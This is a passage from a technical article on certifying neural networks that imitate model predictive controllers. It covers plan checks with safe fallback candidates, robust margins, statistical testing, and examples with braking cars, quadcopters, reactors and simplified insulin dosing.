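For example, a network that never brakes plans at every step to hold 20 m/s for a full second. The last gap at which this plan passes is 60 m, since it then ends with exactly 40 m left. If the system adopts the plan there, the network's new plan one step later, at 58 m, ends at 38 m and fails. The safe candidate is then to hold speed for nine more steps and brake, because line 7 added one braking action at the end. The car follows this candidate down to a gap of 40 m. Each step adds another braking action, so the car brakes fully from there and stops right at the obstacle.

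### Why the system reaches its target

A controller can avoid all violations and still never reach its target. For example, a drone's network might plan at every step to hover for one step and then fly to the target. Each plan is valid, but a drone that always adopts the newest plan hovers forever. The cost comparison in line 4 prevents this. After one step of hovering, the safe candidate is to fly now. This has a lower cost than the network's new plan to hover first, so the system adopts it.

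In general, two inequalities hold from one step to the next:

J(adopted plan at t+1) ≤ J(safe candidate at t+1) ≤ J(adopted plan at t) − ℓ(x(t), u(t))

The first holds because the system adopts a network plan only if its cost is no higher than the candidate's. The second holds because dropping the old plan's first action removes ℓ(x(t), u(t)) from the total cost, and the usual stability condition on the terminal cost W ensures that adding an action of κ at the end does not increase the total.

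Adding up these savings over all steps gives

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … ≤ J(first safe candidate)

The total cost is finite, so the state approaches the target, as it does under a stable MPC. This result also holds however inaccurate the network is. For example, if the first candidate plan has a cost of 500 and every step outside a given region around the target adds at least 5, the system can spend at most 100 steps outside that region.

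The result is slightly weaker than stability, because the system may first move away from the target. Hose and colleagues explain that stability follows if κ takes over or replaces the candidate once the state is in Ω. Only the safety guarantee applies to the braking car. Its cost function rewards driving at 20 m/s, which the car can't do forever with an obstacle ahead, so no suitable W exists.

### Two simulated systems

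Hose and colleagues tested the method on a stirred chemical reactor and on a quadcopter that has to reach a point close to a wall. To make valid plans more likely, they trained the networks on an MPC with slightly tightened limits.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Training examples | 0.9 million | 9.6 million |
| Processor time to compute the examples | 500 core-hours | 4,100 core-hours |
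| Network plans that were valid, from random states | over 99% | 72% |
| Simulations without a violation, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Simulations without a violation, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Safe candidate applied | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Computing time, network and check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Computing time, optimiser | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

In one quadcopter flight, the network's plans were valid for the first 0.6 s. Without the check, the network flew the quadcopter into the wall a few tenths of a second later. With the check, the system used the safe candidate for three time steps, and the quadcopter cleared the wall.

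The two results of 100% are not independent evidence, because the simulator and the check used the same equations. The proof already excluded any violation, so the test could only have revealed a programming error. The unchecked network's results are more informative because they show that the check reduced the share of flights with a broken constraint from 15.2% to zero. The check's simulation added 0.146 ms to the network's 0.065 ms.

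How often the system falls back on the safe candidate is a poor measure of how dangerous a network is. The reactor's network was almost always safe, yet the system rejected its plan about half the time. Of these rejected plans, 99.9% scored worse than the candidate on the MPC's objective, and only 0.2% broke a state constraint. The network's plans were probably so close to the MPC's that the remainder of an earlier good plan was often slightly better than the network's next plan. Of the quadcopter's rejected plans, 72.5% broke a state constraint, 2.6% failed to end in Ω and 40.6% scored worse than the candidate (a plan can fail for several reasons).

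Both systems ran about four orders of magnitude faster than the optimiser, which took 9.6 s in slow cases for the quadcopter. A new decision was due every 0.1 s, so the original MPC could not have flown the quadcopter on that processor. Practical controllers usually start the optimiser from its previous solution. Hose and colleagues did not, and they say this partly explains the long computing times. A single iteration of the optimiser took 2.4 ms, about 11 times as long as the network and check together, but its result might have broken the constraints.

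### What happens with a poor network

If the network's plans always fail the check, the system carries out the first safe candidate to its end and then continues with κ. It remains safe and still reaches the target, but the network contributes nothing, so the quality of control depends entirely on that first candidate.

*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of check and reports a similar result for simulated cars. Its first version, from March 2026, still trained networks on an MPC's plans. The cars had to reach a target and avoid circular obstacles. The better of two network types kept within the constraints in 92.9% of runs with a simple model of the car, but in only 58.7% with a detailed model that included tyre forces and steering delays. With the check, the system used the safe candidate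 in 90.0% of cases with the simple model and 95.6% with the detailed one.

The paper calls these last two percentages shares of runs, but they may be shares of decisions. It also lists 8.2% for a quadcopter network that broke constraints in 15.2% of its runs, and each of those runs would have needed at least one intervention, so that figure must be a share of decisions. If the figures for the cars are too, the cars followed stored plans nearly all the time.

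None of the rejected car plans hit an obstacle before the plan ended. With the detailed model, 90.0% of them failed to end in the terminal set Ω, and more than 70% had a higher cost-function value than the candidate. Each plan covered only 0.4 s, in which braking at the model's limit of 6 m/s² slows the car by 2.4 m/s, so the network had little time to bring the car into Ω. The crashes without the check probably happened for the same reason as the crash of the braking car without a terminal set, whose plans avoided the obstacle only until they ended.

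### Training without demonstrations

The revised version by Clement and colleagues no longer needs a teacher. The network reads the current state and outputs one action, the model predicts the next state, and they repeat these steps until the plan is complete. Because the network uses the same weights at each step, its size does not grow with the horizon. The training program then scores the plan on its control cost, any constraint violations, and whether its cost falls enough to pass the later check. The model consists of known formulas, so the program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the score and adjust the weights accordingly.

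The new method doesn't require solving MPC problems to produce training examples, although it still needs the MPC's model, cost and constraints. Training each policy took between 0.2 and 1.7 hours on a graphics processor. Hose and colleagues needed 37 such hours for their quadcopter, plus 4,100 core-hours to produce examples. The new method should also avoid imitation's tendency to average two good routes round an obstacle, because a network trained on the cost of its own plan is penalized for driving into the obstacle.

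Clement and colleagues also relax the cost comparison, which had rejected so many safe plans for the reactor. The network's plan may now be somewhat more expensive than the safe candidate, by an amount that depends on the step cost. A simple rule of this kind accepts a valid plan at step t+1 if

J(network's plan) ≤ J(safe candidate) + σ ℓ(x(t), u(t))

with σ between 0 and 1. Suppose the last adopted plan cost 100 and the step just taken cost 10. The safe candidate then costs at most 90. If it costs exactly 90, the strict rule rejects a network plan that costs 94, while the relaxed rule with σ = 0.5 accepts anything up to 95. The cost of the adopted plan still falls by at least (1 − σ)ℓ at every step, so the total of all step costs is at most J(first safe candidate)/(1 − σ). With σ = 0.5, this is twice the old bound, but it is still finite, and the system still converges. The constraint check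 stays as strict as before. Near the target the step cost is small, so the tolerance is small there too, and the network has to be more accurate.

Clement and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car avoiding obstacles, a robot arm, a quadcopter and a chain of connected masses. Across the four systems, the controller applied 97.2% to 99.1% of the network's plans. The average cost was within 0.3% of the original MPC's. This is a large improvement on the first version's results for cars, but both the training and the acceptance rule changed, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

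The cost figure covers only runs that both controllers completed. The cost also depends on the first safe candidate. If that candidate is the MPC's own optimal plan, the strict rule guarantees a total cost no higher than that plan's, even with a useless network. Clement and colleagues therefore also started the system with valid but inferior plans and report that replanning by the network helped, which is better evidence that the network itself plans well.

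They also derive statistical bounds on how often the system will apply the network's plans and how far its cost will differ from the MPC's. The bounds use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent tests is likely to be from the true average. For example, if the system applied 98% of the network's plans on average over 1,000 independent runs, the true average would be at least about 94% with 95% confidence. The bounds describe how useful the network is, and safety does not depend on them. They apply only if later runs start from the same range of conditions.

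Safety does depend on the terminal set, for which the evidence is incomplete. The proof requires that κ never takes the state out of Ω and that W falls quickly enough under κ. Clement and colleagues checked these conditions only numerically for the quadcopter and the chain of masses. As with the terminal set of the miniature race car, such a check can miss an exception. If an exception exists, line 7 could produce an invalid candidate, and the induction would fail at that step.

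### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee holds for any network, provided that the model is exact, the state is known, there are no disturbances outside the model, and a valid plan is available at the start.

An error in the measured state can cause a collision. Suppose the braking car's true gap is 41.5 m but its sensor shows 43 m. The plan to hold speed for one step and then brake passes the check, because the simulation leaves 41 m for braking. Only 39.5 m is actually left, and the car hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s. Hose and colleagues leave model errors to future work, and the guarantee by Clement and colleagues does not cover measurement noise.

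If the real system behaves differently from the model, the safe candidate can also become invalid, since it was built for the predicted state. The algorithm never rechecks the candidate against the constraints, and it would have no other plan to apply if it found a violation.

When the model is imperfect, a network whose plans are often rejected makes the system less safe, although the theorem holds however many plans are accepted. Unlike an MPC, a system that keeps rejecting plans replays actions chosen earlier, so deviations can build up. Hose and colleagues reduce this build-up in their two examples by including in each planned action a correction that depends on the current state.

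The constraints also have to stay as they were when the system adopted the plan. If a pedestrian steps onto the road, a previously valid stored plan may lead straight to them. Fail-safe planning accounts for every place that other road users could reach under its assumptions, and a network's plan would have to pass the same test.

The first safe plan is often the easiest requirement to meet. A parked car can stay parked. If a driver switches the system on at 20 m/s, the system needs a valid plan at that moment, and the network's first plan can serve as the first safe candidate if it passes the check. If that plan fails, the system must run an optimiser once or refuse to start.

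### Why the proof does not carry over to insulin

For insulin, stopping the pump is the closest equivalent to braking. Consider a simplified patient in whom only insulin changes glucose, and each unit lowers it by 40 mg/dL in total. Let G be the present glucose and I the units still active in the body. If the pump stops now, glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL as long as

G − 40 × I ≥ 70

The term 40 × I corresponds to the stopping distance. At 120 mg/dL with one unit active, glucose would settle at 80. A plan to give 0.2 more units and then stop lowers glucose to 72 and passes the check, but a plan to give 0.3 more lowers it to 68 and fails.

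The check has to start from the patient's true state, which is hidden. The pump records how much insulin it has delivered, but it can't measure how much has yet to act. If 1.5 units are still active instead of the estimated 1 unit, the plan that passed the check takes glucose to 52 mg/dL. The simulation in line 3 would then have proved the plan safe only for the estimated state.

Unannounced meals can push glucose above the upper limit of 180 mg/dL, because food can raise glucose sooner than insulin can lower it. No set of states exists in which a simple dosing rule keeps glucose below 180 mg/dL whatever the patient eats, so there is no valid Ω and line 7 can't extend the plan. Dropping the upper limit and guaranteeing only that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL would solve the problem of unexpected meals, but glucose could still fall too low if the patient skipped an announced meal. Two units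 given for that meal would take the simplified patient from 130 to 50 mg/dL, even if the pump stopped afterwards. Exercise can also lower glucose unexpectedly. Stopping the pump does not qualify as κ either, because leaving it off indefinitely would cause ketoacidosis from lack of insulin.

Robust MPC can allow for errors of known size by tightening the limits, but the tightened range must still leave room for a plan. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the MPC with state estimation was given every meal in advance, and the training patient's daily glucose peak was still 62 mg/dL higher on average than with the true state. As a rough guide, tightening both limits by that amount would remove 124 mg/dL, which is more than the 110 mg/dL between the limits of 70 and 180.

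## Networks built to inherit a controller's guarantees

Hose and colleagues and Clement and colleagues keep a network safe by checking its plan at every step. A network can also be safe with no check and no fallback running, if its designers establish two things beforehand. The MPC that it copies must stay safe even if something alters each of its actions by any amount up to a limit ε, and the network's action must never differ from the MPC's by more than ε. The network's errors are then alterations that the MPC can tolerate, so the MPC's guarantees, including recursive feasibility, also hold for the network. (ε is now the size of a difference in action, such as 0.5 m/s² of braking, and no longer a rate of mistakes.)

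### From an action error to a disturbance

Let u be the MPC's action and e the network's error, so that the system receives u + e. Alsmeier and colleagues begin by limiting how far this error can move the next state:

‖f(x, u + e) − f(x, u)‖ ≤ L_u ε

L_u is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how strongly a function responds to a change in its input. Here it limits how much a change in the action can change the next state. A second constant, L_x, does the same for a change in the present state. The network's error therefore has the same effect as a disturbance of limited size, and robust MPC can allow for such disturbances. If a new error occurs at every step, the state after n steps can differ from the prediction by at most

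rₙ = (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹) L_u ε

The MPC still predicts without any errors, but it plans within tightened constraints:

- Every planned action stays at least ε inside the limits on actions.
- The predicted state at step n stays at least rₙ inside the limits on states.
- The terminal set has a margin around it, from which the simple controller κ leads back into the set.

These margins are just large enough for the usual proof of recursive feasibility. After one step, an error may have displaced the system by up to L_u ε, so the rest of the old plan leads to slightly different states. The state that was n steps ahead is now n − 1 steps ahead and has moved by at most L_xⁿ⁻¹ L_u ε, which is the difference between rₙ and rₙ₋₁. The old plan therefore still meets the constraints that apply at the new step, and one action from κ completes it.

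If L_x is greater than 1, the margins grow faster and faster along the plan. In an example from Alsmeier and colleagues, a simulated drone controls its altitude with a thrust between −30 and 30 newtons. With L_x = 1.05, a tolerance of 3 newtons and a plan of 30 steps, the tightening removes 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted speed range by the end of the plan. Other robust designs, including the safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, assume that feedback will partly correct each deviation, so their margins level off.

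### A longer stopping distance

The car can brake at no more than 5 m/s². If the network's braking can differ from the MPC's by up to 0.5 m/s², the MPC must plan at most 4.5 m/s² so that the network's command never exceeds the brakes' limit. When the network brakes 0.5 m/s² less than planned, the car slows at only 4.0 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 400/8 = 50 m instead of 40 m, so the terminal set shrinks to the states in which the gap is at least v²/8.

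The car has to begin braking 10 m earlier than with the exact MPC, even if the network's real errors are almost always much smaller than 0.5 m/s². A tolerance of 0.1 m/s² would reduce the required gap to 41.7 m, but the network would have to be five times as accurate. A tolerance of 1 m/s² would increase the gap to 66.7 m. At 2.5 m/s² no gap is large enough, because the MPC could plan to brake at no more than 2.5 m/s², and with an error that large the network might not brake at all.

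The general method leaves more margin than this car needs. If the brakes deliver their maximum when the network commands more, the MPC can plan the full 5 m/s². The worst case is then braking at 4.5 m/s², and the car needs only 44.4 m. The formula for rₙ also leaves extra margin. For the car, L_x is about 1.05 and L_u about 0.1, so after one second (ten steps) the formula reserves 0.63 m of the gap and 0.63 m/s of speed. Braking that is 0.5 m/s² too weak for a second shortens the gap by only 0.25 m and leaves the car 0.5 m/s faster than planned.

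### Why a small average error is not enough

The guarantee requires a limit on the largest error, but ordinary training minimises the average error. That average can be small even when one action is dangerously wrong, as with the 8.4-unit insulin overdose calculated earlier.

Small errors that occur everywhere can also add up. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie study a learner that is given only recorded demonstrations and does not know how the system responds to its actions. Their other assumptions favour the learner. The system and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and any disturbance dies out exponentially, both under the expert's control and without any control.

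They nevertheless construct problems in which imitation fails badly. Let H be the number of steps, and εₙ the average error that a learner can achieve on the expert's own states with n demonstrations. For every learning method there is a version of the problem in which the extra cost in use is at least

C × min(1.05ᴴ εₙ, c)

C is a fixed constant, and c is an upper limit that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and more than 17,000 after 200. The result applies to any smooth policy that uses only the current state and is either deterministic or adds the same random noise in every state. Most networks trained to copy an MPC meet these conditions.

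The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In each system, the expert can correct a certain deviation, but the same correction would make the deviation grow in the other system. The expert never deviates in this way, so the learner can't tell which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not reproduce the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. Any smooth policy that does reproduce them makes the deviation grow in at least one of the systems. In a simulation of such a problem, the learned policy performed worse as training continued, although its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Every learned policy in the simulation performed worse than purely random actions.

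This does not contradict the T²ε bound or the later result by Foster and colleagues. In those results, any difference from the expert, however small, counts as a mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can reduce its error to about 1/n with n examples and still never match a continuous action exactly. Its mistake rate is then 100%, so the older bounds are uninformative.

They also identify several ways out:

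- **A known model.** A learner that knows the system's dynamics can consider only policies that keep the system stable. Errors then no longer multiply, although finding such a policy may take a lot of computation.
- **Varied demonstrations.** If the expert's states are spread out widely enough, for instance because someone added noise to the expert's actions, even plain copying has an error that grows only in proportion to H.
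- **More complex policies.** Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or whose randomness depends on the state, can escape this particular construction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* later proved that committing to several actions prevents exponential growth under certain conditions, and that exploratory demonstrations do so under others.

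The last of these remedies can also fail if the system is unstable without control, like a pole balanced on a cart. Simchowitz and colleagues construct unstable systems in which errors grow like 2ᴴ for every method that learns only from recordings, whatever kind of policy it produces. This result does not cover DAgger, because DAgger queries the expert during training.

An MPC's designers already have a model, so they can use the first remedy. The theorem therefore does not rule out a safe copy of an MPC, but it implies that a small error on recorded data does not prove the copy is safe. Designers also need to use the model to show how the system responds to the remaining errors.

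### Testing random runs

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, test whether a trained network stays within the tolerance:

1. Draw a random starting state from which the MPC has a solution.
2. Let the network control the simulated system until it reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller κ can take over.
3. Compute the MPC's action at every state along the way. The run passes only if the two actions never differ by more than ε.
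4. Repeat this for p independent runs and record the share that pass.

Each test is a whole run because the statistics require independent tests and the states within a run are related. A whole run also includes the states that the network's own errors lead to, so the test captures the effects of distribution shift.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured share exceeds the true share by m or more is at most exp(−2pm²). For a margin of 1% and 99% confidence,

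exp(−2p × 0.01²) = 0.01, so p = ln(100)/0.0002 ≈ 23,000

Hertneck and colleagues use a version that limits errors in both directions, which requires about 26,500 runs. Neither number depends on how many variables the system has.

Hertneck and colleagues use a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables as their example. The tolerance for network error was 0.0051, about a quarter of 1% of the range of the coolant flow, and the tightening reduced the limits by about 27% at the end of a 180-step plan. An older method of tightening would have allowed errors of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve. They trained the network on 1.6 million examples, and it passed 99.87% of 34,980 test runs. Subtracting the 0.87% margin for this number of runs leaves 99%, so they conclude with 99% confidence that the network is safe from at least 99% of starting states. The whole procedure took about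 500 hours on a four-core computer.

Strictly, the 99% confidence applies only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. The procedure adds runs until the test passes, which gives a poor network several chances to pass. However, Hoeffding's inequality gives a very conservative bound when failures are rare. About 45 of the 34,980 runs failed, and an exact calculation from these numbers puts the true failure rate below 0.2% with 99% confidence, so the conclusion probably holds. The failed runs were not necessarily dangerous, since a run fails as soon as one action differs by more than ε.

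For some uses, 99% is too low. If every car journey counted as one run, up to one journey in 100 could lack a guarantee. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about 4.6 million runs without a failure, and would have to solve the MPC problem at every step of each run. The starting states would also have to be drawn in the proportions that occur in real use, because a test that starts mostly on dry roads gives little information about failures on ice.

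*Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) uses the same inequality for another type of learned controller. It tests directly whether each run is stable and whether it respects the constraints, then averages the two results. The average can overstate safety. If every run is stable but 2% break a constraint, the average is 99%, although only 98% of runs met both conditions.

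### A robot arm without the guarantee

In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a real robot arm. A real arm never moves exactly as its model predicts, so they divided the tolerance into one part for the model's error and one for the network's. In the braking example, if the brakes may be 0.3 m/s² weaker than the model assumes, only 0.2 m/s² of the 0.5 m/s² tolerance is left for the network's error.

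They first ran the robust MPC on the arm. In thousands of runs, the arm never came close to an obstacle, but the controller could make a new decision only every 400 ms. They then trained a network with about 5 million parameters to copy a simpler version of the MPC, using roughly 50 million examples. To make learning easier, this version left out the obstacles and kept only the constraint that prevents the arm from hitting itself. The network made a decision every 40 ms and followed a moving target more closely.

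The network failed the test because its error was within the tolerance at only about 90% of the sampled points, which Nubert and colleagues acknowledge is too low for a guarantee on whole runs. The network makes 25 decisions a second. If each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the tolerance, all 25 would meet it in only 7% of one-second stretches. Successive decisions are related, so the real share is probably higher.

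In the experiments, the researchers observed no failures of the learned controller, but its commands sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits. They attribute this mainly to measurement noise, amplified by a strong feedback controller running alongside the network. The robust design had not allowed for that noise.

### A bound for every state

A test of random runs always leaves open the possibility of rare exceptions. Alsmeier and colleagues instead derive a bound on the error at every state. Let x be the present state and x* a training example close to it. Between x* and x, the MPC's action can change by at most L_MPC times the distance, and the network's by at most L_NN times the distance. At x* itself, the two differ by at most ε_D, the largest error on the training data. Together, this gives

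‖MPC(x) − network(x)‖ ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN) ‖x − x*‖ + ε_D

The error therefore cannot exceed ε if every state has a suitable training example within the distance

δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

The main theorem states that, if this holds and the MPC is robust to errors of size ε, the network is recursively feasible and stable with probability 1. The theorem allows for bounded random disturbances, provided the MPC's margins account for them.

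The method was tested on a simulated reactor whose state is four concentrations. The tolerance was 0.05, or 10% of the range of the feed the controller adjusts. L_MPC was estimated at 3.15, and training kept L_NN below 3.5. With ε_D = 0.01, these values give δ = 0.04/6.65 = 0.006. Each concentration can vary by 0.4, and covering the usable states at this distance took 6,417,883 examples.

In 100 simulated runs with 16,000 decisions, neither the network nor the MPC broke a constraint. The network's largest error was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than the tolerance, so the margins were much wider than the network needed. The formula for rₙ gives a tightening of about 0.05 at each end of the concentration range by the ninth step, which removes a quarter of the range. About 70% of the tightening is due to the tolerance for the network's errors, and the rest to other disturbances.

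The table compares this test with the others. The robot arm's network has 11 inputs because it receives the target position as well as the arm's state.

| | Reactor (2018) | Robot arm | Reactor (2026) | Drone altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network inputs | 2 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Training examples | 1.6 million | about 50 million | 6.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Evidence for the bound | random runs | about 90% of points passed | coverage | coverage |
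| Average computing time, MPC | 710 ms | about 200 ms | 20.7 ms | 41.8 ms |
| Average computing time, network | 3 ms | 1 ms | 0.59 ms | 0.52 ms |

For the 2026 reactor, the longest computing times were 86 ms for the MPC and 1.9 ms for the network.

### Estimated constants and sudden jumps

The proof by Alsmeier and colleagues is deterministic, but one of its inputs, L_MPC, is an estimate. They calculated a valid upper limit for L_NN from the network's weights, but they took the value of 3.15 for L_MPC from measurements of how fast the MPC's action changes at 10,000 points. The action could change faster between those points. However, the network's largest training error was 0.0014 instead of the permitted 0.01, so the bound still holds if L_MPC is as high as 4.6.

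A more serious problem arises where the MPC's action jumps. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, and its MPC steers 10° left from one position and 10° right from a position a millimetre away. A network's output changes continuously, so it has to pass through zero somewhere near the jump. Its error there is 10°, and more training data cannot reduce it. The designers would have to change the MPC, for example by making it always pass on the left, or accept a tolerance of 10°.

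To handle jumps in the MPC's action, the theorem also requires the training example x* to lie in the same region as x, where a region is an area within which the action changes smoothly. Alsmeier and colleagues point out that these regions can have any shape, and that placing examples densely does not by itself ensure that the nearest one is in the right region. They rely on heuristics to choose a sufficient density. They argue that a randomly disturbed system will almost never be exactly on a boundary between regions, but it can often be close to one.

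### How coverage scales

The number of examples needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with the number of variables. With points spaced 0.1 apart along each side, a unit square takes about 10² points, a unit cube 10³, and a four-dimensional cube still only 10⁴. An insulin network that reads the last two hours of glucose, at one reading every five minutes, has 24 inputs and would need 10²⁴ points. If each example took 20.7 ms to compute, as it did with the reactor's MPC, a single processor would need more than 600 trillion years.

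In practice, designers could leave out most of these points, because glucose cannot jump from 60 to 300 mg/dL and back within ten minutes. But they would first have to show which sequences of readings are impossible, and a faulty sensor can produce sequences that a patient's glucose would not follow. Castillo and colleagues' filtering method spreads the examples over the conditions that occur in the simulator, but it doesn't bound the error without limits on how fast the MPC and the network change between examples.

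Halving δ in 24 dimensions multiplies the number of points by 2²⁴, or almost 17 million. A designer can increase δ by accepting a larger tolerance, which requires wider margins, or by choosing an MPC whose action changes more gently. A statistical test avoids this growth in the number of points, so it is more practical for systems with many variables, even though it allows exceptions.

### Certifying stability through the cost

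Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, do not limit the difference between the two actions. They limit how much worse the network's plan is than the MPC's, as measured by the MPC's own cost J. Let d be the distance from the target, and J* the cost of the best plan. If the network's plans always meet the constraints and satisfy

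J(network's plan) ≤ J* + ηd² + β

with η small enough, then J* follows the rule

J*(next step) ≤ ρ J*(now) + β

for some ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, for example, J* falls until it is no higher than 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the system settles near its target. If β is zero, it converges to the target itself. This condition permits large differences in action where they hardly affect the cost. A network that passes an obstacle on the other side at the same cost would meet it, although its steering could be very different from the MPC's.

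The network's plans must first meet the constraints, but only 38.56% did so for a simulated pair of connected water tanks. Wang and colleagues therefore correct each plan by solving up to ten simple optimisation problems, which raised the share to 99.92%. Both percentages were measured on the states used to train the network. The corrected controller still has to optimise in real time, but it took 1.3 ms on average, compared with 140 ms for the MPC and 0.04 ms for the network alone.

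The second requirement is a limit on the extra cost across all states. Wang and colleagues divide the state space into regions and calculate a limit for each from 165 random samples. Each limit is valid for at least 95% of the states in its region, with 99% confidence. That confidence applies to each region separately, and the algorithm examined up to 200 regions.

They state that this does not by itself prove stability. The theorem requires the limit to hold at every state, because a system that passes through a state where the limit fails may leave the region where the proof applies. Their results suggest that the corrected controller brings the tanks close to the target water levels, but do not yet prove that it does.

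### What a certificate would require for cars and insulin

Of these systems, the drone is the closest to a car. Its network controls only altitude and vertical speed, yet covering them took 1.2 million examples. The largest error in 100 simulated flights was 1.35 newtons, within the tolerance of 3. A car in traffic would need many more variables. Describing the car and five nearby vehicles with four numbers each would take 24, as many as two hours of glucose readings. A network that steers from camera images has thousands of inputs, too many to cover with a grid.

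A privileged teacher also limits how small the tolerance can be, because the network must give the same output for all conditions that produce the same sensor readings, even when the teacher's outputs differ. If the teacher gives 1 unit of insulin per hour in one such condition and 2 in another, the tolerance cannot be below 0.5 units per hour, however large the network or its training set. This limit applies to the insulin policy of Chen and colleagues and to the camera-driven AutoRally car, but not to the network of Castillo and colleagues, whose teacher is not privileged.

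Tightened constraints would also limit how an insulin controller can respond to low glucose. With a tolerance of 0.1 units per hour, the MPC could never plan to stop the pump, because its planned rate must be at least 0.1. The network can exceed that plan by another 0.1, so it might deliver 0.2 units per hour while glucose is falling. Most adults need more background insulin than this, but a small child may not. If the pump treats negative doses as zero, the MPC can plan to stop it, and the network would then deliver at most 0.1 units per hour.

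A statistical test would be feasible for such a network. UVA's researchers simulated about 4.5 million patient-days to train theirs, and Hoeffding's inequality requires only 23,000 independent days for a margin of 1%. If the network stayed within the tolerance on all of those days, the test would certify 99% of days, which leaves a daily user without a guarantee on up to three or four days a year. The simulated days would also have to include illnesses, failed infusions and faulty sensors about as often as they occur in real life.
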